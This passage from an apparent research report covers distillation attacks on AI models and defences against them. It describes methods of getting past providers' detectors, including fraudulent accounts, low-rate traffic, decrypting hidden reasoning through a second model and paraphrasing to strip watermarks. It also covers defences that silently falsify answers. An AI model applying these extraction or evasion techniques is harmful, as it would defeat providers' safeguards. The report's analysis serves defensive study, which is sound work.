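The copies lost between 0.5 and 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. Flipping 10% of the labels would lower the physics service's accuracy by almost ten points, to about 86%. The thief's copy, at 90.0%, would then be more accurate than the service honest customers pay for.

The copies' agreement with the victim fell further, from 92.7% to 84.1% for the physics authors. Most of this drop probably comes from comparing the copies with the victim's labels after flipping, since even a perfect copy of the original model would disagree with about 10% of those labels.

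Random flips did more damage to some other attacks. An attacker who trained the whole network on 100 random Reddit queries got a copy with 28.6% accuracy instead of 47.0%. With only ten queries to a classifier of medical papers, a single false answer matters, and Podhajski and colleagues' own attack fell from 67.0% to 57.2%, though results varied widely between runs.

### When noise hurts the thief more than the user

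Random errors largely cancel out in training, but constant ones do not. Suppose a model returns 2x for every input x, and the owner makes each answer 0.5 too high or too low at random. Every answer an honest user gets is off by 0.5, but a thief who fits a line through thousands of answers ends up close to 2x. If the owner instead adds 0.5 every time, the thief learns 2x + 0.5, which has the same error as the user's answers.

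Wang, Yang and Ding prove more general versions of this. They measure protection by the copy's error when the attacker uses the best strategy on the model that is hardest to copy, and compare only defences with the same utility loss U. One theorem covers attackers who use the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts by averaging the stored answers to similar inputs. The table shows how the copy's squared error depends on the number of queries n.

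| Defence | Size of the copy's squared error, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| None | At most n^(−2α/d) |
| Independent random noise | (U/n)^(2α/(2α + d)) |
| The same constant added to every answer | U |

Here d is the number of input features and α describes how smooth the model is. With α = 1, the output changes at most in proportion to a change in the input. For α = 1, d = 1, U = 0.01 and n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the copy's squared error under random noise is 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than the honest user's. Under constant noise it is 0.01, the same as the honest user's, and the theorem shows that no other defence with the same U can make the copy's error larger by more than a constant factor.

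Noise can hurt this kind of thief much more than the user if the owner knows the thief's method. Wang, Yang and Ding consider a thief who fits polynomials of several degrees and picks one by weighing fit against complexity. Their defence, Order Disguise, adds errors that resemble a polynomial of a higher degree. The thief then picks too high a degree, and the copy makes large errors on new inputs. Under the theorem's conditions, the ratio of the copy's error to the user's loss grows without limit as the number of queries increases. But the owner must see the whole batch of queries before answering any of them, which most prediction services can't do.

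Another theorem covers label-only access to a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary. The copy's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of queries, both without a defence and when the owner flips fewer than half the labels at random. Random flips may force the thief to send several times as many queries, but they don't prevent an accurate copy. If the owner instead shifts the boundary so that 2% of honest queries get a different label, the copy's error stays at around 2% however many queries the thief sends.

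These theorems assume that thieves and honest users send the same kind of inputs. Poisoning for performance degradation (PPD) depends on their inputs being different, so the theorems don't cover a case where the detector flags 70% of a thief's queries and 5% of a customer's. In that case, the owner can harm the copy more than the customer without knowing how the thief trains it. The theorems apply more closely when the thief has in-distribution data, and they suggest that a few random errors will then do little harm to the copy.

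Wang, Yang and Ding also tested their ideas on a classifier trained on 159,566 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to recognise toxic ones. Without a defence, 1,000 queries were enough to make a copy that was 85% accurate. Randomly shuffling the probabilities or applying reverse sigmoid hardly hindered the thief. Adaptive Misinformation also had little effect, especially when the thief's queries came from the same source as the training data.

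The paper's own defence, Misleading Shift, finds the most common class among the queries and, in every answer, multiplies that class's probability by e^δ, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Copies trained on these answers put almost every comment in that class. If most comments are harmless and δ = 2, a comment with an original toxicity score of 0.70 comes back as 0.24, and the returned label is "toxic" only if the original score exceeds 0.88.

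If poisoning shifts toxicity scores downward, honest moderators would miss many toxic comments. The average loss of accuracy could still look small because toxic comments are rare. Since the shift preserves the order of the comments, a thief with a few hand-labelled comments might undo much of the damage by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.12.

### Falsifying answers without telling the user

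An owner could refuse suspicious queries instead of answering them falsely, or limit how many queries each account can send. Honest users would generally prefer this. A clinic can ask a doctor if it receives no answer, but it may act on a false one. In the false-alarm example, refusal would still cause 49,500 failures, but users would be able to see them.

Refusal also does less damage to the copy than poisoning. If the owner refuses 35,000 of a thief's 50,000 queries, the thief still has 15,000 true answers. Falsifying those 35,000 answers instead contaminates 70% of the training set until the thief finds and removes them. A query limit is useful against attacks that need millions of queries, but it would have to be very low to stop the 100-query attack on graph networks.

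A refusal also warns the thief. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and FBI say that the companies they accuse of copying language models switch automatically to another access route when a provider tries to block them. The agencies say these companies also check the quality of answers to detect countermeasures. Poisoning answers silently may therefore delay discovery without preventing it.

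Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies recommend stronger measures as the evidence grows. Providers that only suspect copying can vary the form of correct answers or quietly send the requests to a less capable model. Once they have confirmed malicious copying, they can alter the answers without notice. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers to suspected Chinese...*, likewise says the recommendation is for high-confidence cases.

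A single alarm rarely gives that much confidence. In the example with a false positive rate of 5%, a flagged query has only a 16% chance of being hostile. An owner who followed the same principle for a classifier would respond to a first alarm with a refusal or a human check, and falsify answers only after gathering more evidence about the account. Categorical inference poisoning instead falsifies answers based on single queries, which protects against thieves with many accounts but exposes a larger number of honest customers to false answers.

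Even rare false labels may be unacceptable in safety-critical uses. *Attackers Can Do Better* considers changing labels unfeasible there and wherever service quality is crucial. The owner of a medical classifier could replace PPD with refusals and accept weaker protection, but PBD has no such substitute because its mark consists of false answers that the thief learns.

Owners could tell customers that the service may falsify some answers, without revealing which ones. Customers could then decide whether to use the service and which results to check. Disclosure would also prompt thieves to look for false answers, though Zhang and colleagues already assume an attacker who can adjust the data before training. Without disclosure, customers pay for answers that the owner has deliberately made wrong and have no reason to check them.

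The owner could also exempt customers whose identity and purpose it has verified. This would spare a hospital false answers, but a thief who passed the check or gained access to the hospital's account would receive true answers to every query.

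## Falsifying the answers of language models

When a language model answers a question, someone who wants to copy it can learn from every word of the reply. The model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The copier stores the question q and the answer's tokens w₁ to wₙ, then trains a surrogate f to reduce

−Σₜ log f(wₜ | q, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

This is the loss of a classifier trained on labels, summed over the answer, with each token as the label for the text before it. A 300-token answer provides 300 labels, while a query to a label-only image classifier provides one.

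Text also gives the owner more ways to interfere than a bare label does. A correct solution to an equation can be written in many ways, and the owner can look for one that helps the reader but is of little use for training a copy. But mistakes can do more harm, since one altered line can break a program and a customer may not notice the change in a long answer.

Many recent models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. A copy trained on this reasoning can learn how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal study of how much the reasoning helps students, the models that learn from another model's output. Some students trained on the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that users normally see, while others trained on the exact reasoning. According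 to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, the students with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, and further training did not remove their advantage.

Tests for unfamiliar inputs, such as the energy score, are of little use here. Customers of a general-purpose language model ask about anything, so an unusual prompt is no sign of theft, and a thief's prompt can look ordinary. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic became suspicious only because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

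### The campaigns described in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per account. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests, and said that other companies had seen some of the same actors. It also described resellers who mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and said that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

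None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Even if the numbers are right, they are weak evidence of how much the copies improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity a crude measure, because training on another model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse.

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract reasoning that the company hides from users. OpenAI's service sends this reasoning to the user's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request so that the company doesn't have to store it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, one of the operators' methods was to take a block from one conversation and ask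 a model in another to decrypt it. The operators did not break the encryption itself. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from over 4,000 users. It said that some of these attempts may have failed, and that it had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. The evidence for the weakness itself is stronger. In August, independent researchers published a similar attack on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in which a weaker model wrote out a stronger one's encrypted reasoning. OpenAI confirmed that the attack routes reported to it were real.

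Tom's Hardware recounts a second accusation by Anthropic, from September. Moonshot allegedly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The requests came from real customers and averaged fewer than six per account per day, so a detector that examined only the prompts, or one account at a time, would have had very little evidence of the scheme.

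In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further than the companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called this copying the core of the six companies' development strategy. They said, for example, that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

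At least one detail in the advisory is doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. This may be a mistake about dates, and it doesn't refute the wider accusation.

Moonshot had already denied in July that it made Kimi K3 by distillation. Chinese officials have defended the practice more generally. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November, describes a July meeting in Chengdu at which US officials raised the matter. According to a US official, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal. It also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that companies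 and universities openly described training models on the answers of US ones.

### The agencies' recommendation

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three immediate measures: detecting suspicious activity, sharing information between companies, and changing the answers. They advise providers to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" to make copying less worthwhile. The advisory's summary requires only suspicion, but according to press accounts, its detailed advice reserves silently falsified answers for confirmed cases.

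With categorical inference poisoning, a provider decides from a single query whether to falsify the answer. The agencies instead tell providers to look at accounts, and suggest checking whether a new account immediately uses its maximum allowance or an ordinary subscription has as much traffic as a large company. An account that sends six requests a day would pass both checks, which is probably why the agencies also want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records.

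Once a provider suspects an account, it still has to decide how to change the answers it sends. Researchers have proposed at least three methods of antidistillation, or changing answers so that a model trained on them learns less.

### Antidistillation sampling

In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling (ADS), which changes how the victim model picks each token. Like gradient redirection for classifiers, it uses a proxy for the copier's unknown model and favours answers that would push the proxy's weights in a harmful direction.

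The owner begins by measuring the proxy's loss on some held-out prompts and calculating its gradient g, the direction in which the weights would have to move for the loss to rise fastest. This needs to happen only once. If a copier later trains on a token w, the weights move in the direction that makes w more likely, ∇ log p(w). The training step therefore raises the loss if g and ∇ log p(w) point in similar directions, that is, if their inner product is positive. The owner can estimate this product without calculating a new gradient for every token:

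Δ(w) = [log p(w; θ + εg) − log p(w; θ)] / ε

Here θ stands for the proxy's weights and ε is a small number. If a small move in the harmful direction makes w more likely, then training on w tends to move the weights in that direction. The victim model then picks the next token with a probability proportional to

exp( log v(w)/τ + λΔ(w) )

where v(w) is the victim's own probability for the token, τ is the temperature, which controls how varied the text is, and λ is the strength of the defence.

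Suppose the victim model can continue a sentence with "so" (probability 0.6) or "thus" (probability 0.4). With τ = 0.9 and no defence, it picks "thus" 39% of the time. Now suppose moving the proxy's weights by ε = 0.01 along g lowers its log-probability for "so" by 0.05 and raises its log-probability for "thus" by 0.05. Δ is then −5 for "so" and 5 for "thus". With λ = 0.1, the victim model picks "thus" 63% of the time. Either word suits the reader, but the owner hopes that thousands of such choices will make the answers bad training data.

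The method takes a lot of compute because the owner has to run the proxy twice for every token, once with its normal weights and once with the altered ones. It can also make the answer worse, because a less likely word is often harmless but is sometimes a wrong digit. If one token in 1,000 spoils the solution, 39% of 500-token solutions will be wrong. A smaller λ reduces this risk but also weakens the defence.

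### DOGe

Li and colleagues proposed DOGe, short for defensive output generation, in 2025. Instead of adjusting each choice of token, the owner retrains the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into token probabilities. The objective has two parts:

minimise over H: E[ −log p_H(a | q) ] − λ · E[ D(p_H, p_S) ]

H is the last layer, a is a correct answer to question q, p_H is the retrained model's output and p_S is the output of a proxy for the copier. D is the KL divergence between the two. The first part keeps the model's answers correct. The second rewards word choices that differ from the proxy's, so that a small model has trouble learning from them. The structure resembles MISLEADER's.

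Once the owner has retrained the layer, each answer takes no longer than before, and the owner needs no proxy while the service runs. Using the new layer for everyone changes every customer's answers, but the owner could avoid this by keeping both layers and using the new one only for suspected copiers. The first part of the objective also protects correct answers more than clear explanations, so the reasoning could become harder to follow even when the conclusion is right.

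### Trace rewriting

In trace rewriting, which Ma and colleagues published in 2026, the victim model first writes its answer. A language model then rewrites the answer, following instructions that the owner has optimised, and the customer receives only the new version. The new text should remain correct and useful to a reader, but a model trained on it should learn less. For example, the rewriter might merge several steps of a calculation into one, which a person can follow but a small model may not be able to imitate.

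This method needs no access to the victim's weights or token probabilities, so even a company that rents someone else's model could use it. But it requires writing each answer twice, and the customer cannot start reading until the first version is complete. The rewriter may also introduce mistakes.

### A honeypot made of true facts

*Let Them Steal* describes Knowledge Trap, a defence from June 2026 that wastes an attacker's queries without making any answer false. It works against attackers who draw the topics of their next questions from earlier answers. The model's owner tries to lead them towards facts that are true but useless for the tasks their copy of the model is meant to perform.

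The owner asks a language model for suitable topics. For a medical service, one of these is humoral pathology, the old doctrine that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. The owner trains a small test model on the candidates and keeps only those that raise its score on the relevant tasks by no more than 0.02. The answer about each of the remaining 1,500 topics mentions three of the others, so an attacker who follows the references never returns to useful medical topics.

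To find attackers, the owner gives each query a suspicion score. With the published settings, this is

s = 0.20 + 0.15·L + 0.15·K + min(0.35, 0.7·(t + 1)/B)

L is 1 if the query is at least eight tokens long, K measures the presence of words such as "define" and "explain", t counts the queries in the session, and B is the attacker's query budget. When s exceeds 0.6, the owner adds a sentence that mentions a honeypot topic to the normal answer. With a budget of 1,000 queries, long queries with the keywords cross this threshold after about 140 queries, and long queries without them cross it after about 360.

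Customers who ask enough long questions containing the word "explain" in one session will also receive the extra sentence, although it does them little harm. The owner also has to guess B, and an attacker can stay below the threshold by starting a new session every 100 queries.

The paper tested the defence with GPT-4.1 as the victim and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as the surrogate, in medicine, finance and law. The copies' agreement with the victim fell by 6.2% on average, and honest users' answers remained as accurate as before. This is a modest effect compared with the paper's theorem about wasted queries. If an attacker has F untried topics on the list, each added sentence contributes k honeypot topics and n queries remain, the theorem puts the wasted share at no less than

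1 − (1 − k/(F + k))ⁿ

For F = 100, k = 3 and n = 500, this expression is over 99.9%. But it is also the chance that at least one of n random picks hits a honeypot topic, which is far easier to achieve than wasting nearly every query, so the theorem's claim is probably too strong. The defence is also less effective against an attacker who prepares all the questions in advance, since the extra sentences cannot influence those questions.

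### A test of ten defences

Most of these methods had been tested only by their designers, on different models and attacks. In October 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared ten defences and six attacks under common conditions in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* They tested the defences with the openly available 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the victim and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model as the surrogate. To compare the attacks, they used two Llama models, with 70 billion and eight billion parameters. The attackers normally sent 1,000 queries, most based on real users' requests to chatbots.

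Three of the attacks matter most for the defences. SeqKD trains the surrogate directly on the victim's answers to a fixed set of questions. QEDKS also trains on the victim's answers, but generates its questions from templates and earlier answers. SODA first makes a SeqKD copy, then trains it to prefer the victim's answers to its own.

The table shows the copies' average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

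| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Only antidistillation sampling against QEDKS made a clear difference, of 3.5 percentage points. Trace rewriting lowered accuracy in all three cases, but by less than one point. DOGe slightly improved the QEDKS copy, and antidistillation sampling slightly improved the SODA copy. Since each figure comes from a single copy, differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

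The undefended attacks may have taken little from the victim, so these results don't prove that the methods are useless. Liu and colleagues also measured how closely the copies' answers resembled the victim's, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1 and unrelated sentences score about 0. The undefended SeqKD copy scored −0.02. In the experiments with Llama models, SeqKD copies were 60.7% accurate after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. Since a hundred times more stolen answers didn't improve accuracy, most of the copies' ability probably came from their original training, which no defence of the victim can take away.

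The benchmark also does not show how much quality the protected answers lose, because Liu and colleagues tested the copies trained on them but did not measure whether customers would find the answers worse. A defence that barely affects the copy would not be worth using if it noticeably harmed customers.

An attacker might also avoid poisoned reasoning by discarding it, much as attackers of classifiers discard the probabilities. Model Leeching, another of the six attacks, trains only on answers extracted from the victim's text. After 1,000 queries, its copy was 61.1% accurate, almost exactly the same as the SeqKD copy, although its style was much less like the victim's. Liu and colleagues did not test Model Leeching against the three antidistillation methods.

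### Detectors and hidden marks in the same test

The other seven defences did no better overall. Three of them look for suspicious queries in batches of 50. MMD and SEAT detected every batch from QEDKS, whose templates and follow-up questions form a distinctive pattern. Against SeqKD, which sends ordinary questions, MMD caught none of the 20 batches and SEAT caught one. PRADA, which looks at distances between queries, caught one SeqKD batch and none from QEDKS.

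MMD and SEAT raised no false alarms, but Liu and colleagues checked this on only four honest batches. A detector that wrongly flags one honest batch in five would pass this check 41% of the time. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether these detectors are reliable enough to decide who receives falsified answers.

Three more defences, ADFP, GINSEW and Radioactivity, mark a model's answers with a statistical signal that a copy is supposed to inherit. None gave consistent evidence. In one case, the Radioactivity test gave a QEDKS copy a p-value of about 0.00000003, normally overwhelming evidence of the mark, but gave almost the same value to a copy trained on unmarked answers, so something other than the mark must have caused the result. The last defence, DuFFin, compares a suspect model's answers to test questions with the victim's. It gave its highest score to a model that was not a copy,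 although that model came from the same Qwen family as the victim.

### Rewriting the stolen answers

A copier can also try to clean the answers before training, for example by having another model rewrite them. Liu and colleagues tested this with DIPPER, a model that paraphrases text, and with a program that translated the answers into French and back. They applied both to answers with hidden marks and trained new SeqKD copies on the results. The table shows the accuracy of these copies, compared with 58.3% for a copy trained on unmarked answers.

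| Answers used for training | ADFP | GINSEW | Radioactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, not rewritten | 60.3% | 56.3% | 58.1% |
| Paraphrased | 56.7% | 56.2% | 56.1% |
| Translated twice | 48.9% | 51.1% | 48.6% |

Translation damaged the training data and lowered the copies' scores by between 5 and 11 points. Paraphrasing lowered them by at most 3.6 points, and in one case by almost nothing, so a copier who wants an able model could still use it. Both methods also made the copies' answers much less similar to the victim's, though this is partly to be expected when the wording changes.

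It is less clear whether rewriting removes the marks, because they were barely detectable in the copies before rewriting. ADFP left no trace, and GINSEW's signal was no stronger in the marked copy than in an unmarked one. Radioactivity's p-value for the marked copy was 0.31, too high to serve as evidence in court. It rose to 0.53 after paraphrasing and to 0.80 after translation.

Liu and colleagues did not apply either method to answers protected by antidistillation sampling, DOGe or trace rewriting. Antidistillation sampling depends on the exact wording, so a paraphrase might undo much of its effect. Paraphrasing would be less likely to help if the protected answer left out whole steps, because the paraphraser would have to work out the missing steps.

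### What the companies report doing

The measures Anthropic announced on 12 October 2026 mainly restrict access to Claude's reasoning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three of them. Anthropic controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, which should stop a copier from collecting encrypted reasoning with one account and decoding it through another. A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic also bans persistent abusers, limits their usage or charges them for blocked queries.

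According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic said that these measures had reduced the harvested data by about 90% to 99%, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. Anthropic measured both figures itself. The first can include only extraction that Anthropic can detect, so it would exclude copiers who found a new method. Anthropic named Z.ai among the companies that had tried to copy Claude, and Z.ai did not immediately reply to Reuters.

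If the second figure is right, it is far better than the 5% that researchers often use to compare detectors. The measures still cost Anthropic money. The company said it had turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks.

Anthropic's percentages describe the data copiers obtained, whereas Liu and colleagues measured how well the copies worked, so the results are hard to compare. In the benchmark, SeqKD copies were as accurate with 100 answers as with 10,000, so cutting the data by 99% does not necessarily make a copy much worse. However, those attackers had a small budget and no access to hidden reasoning, while the campaigns Anthropic describes involved millions of exchanges. Copiers who depend on reasoning data at that scale may well suffer more from such a cut.

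OpenAI has taken a similar approach. In November, it said that in its own tests, automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra's original safeguards and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra's updated safeguards. For reasoning generated in the current request, Asianet Newsable reports that the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The tests do not measure how well someone can copy the model from its visible answers, which every customer still receives.

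None of these accounts confirms that a provider falsifies answers to suspected copiers, though a provider that did so would have good reason not to disclose it. In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without harming legitimate customers, but did not explain how they would work. The reports of its October measures mention blocking, bans and charges, but not altered answers.

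*Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, in March 2026. A developer who read the code, alex000kim (2026), found a setting that asks Anthropic's server to add descriptions of non-existent tools to the model's instructions. Anyone who recorded the traffic to train a rival model would have these decoys in their data. Anthropic can turn the setting on or off, and its presence in the code does not show that the company used it against copiers. The setting is related to falsifying answers, but it changes the model's instructions rather than the answers customers receive.
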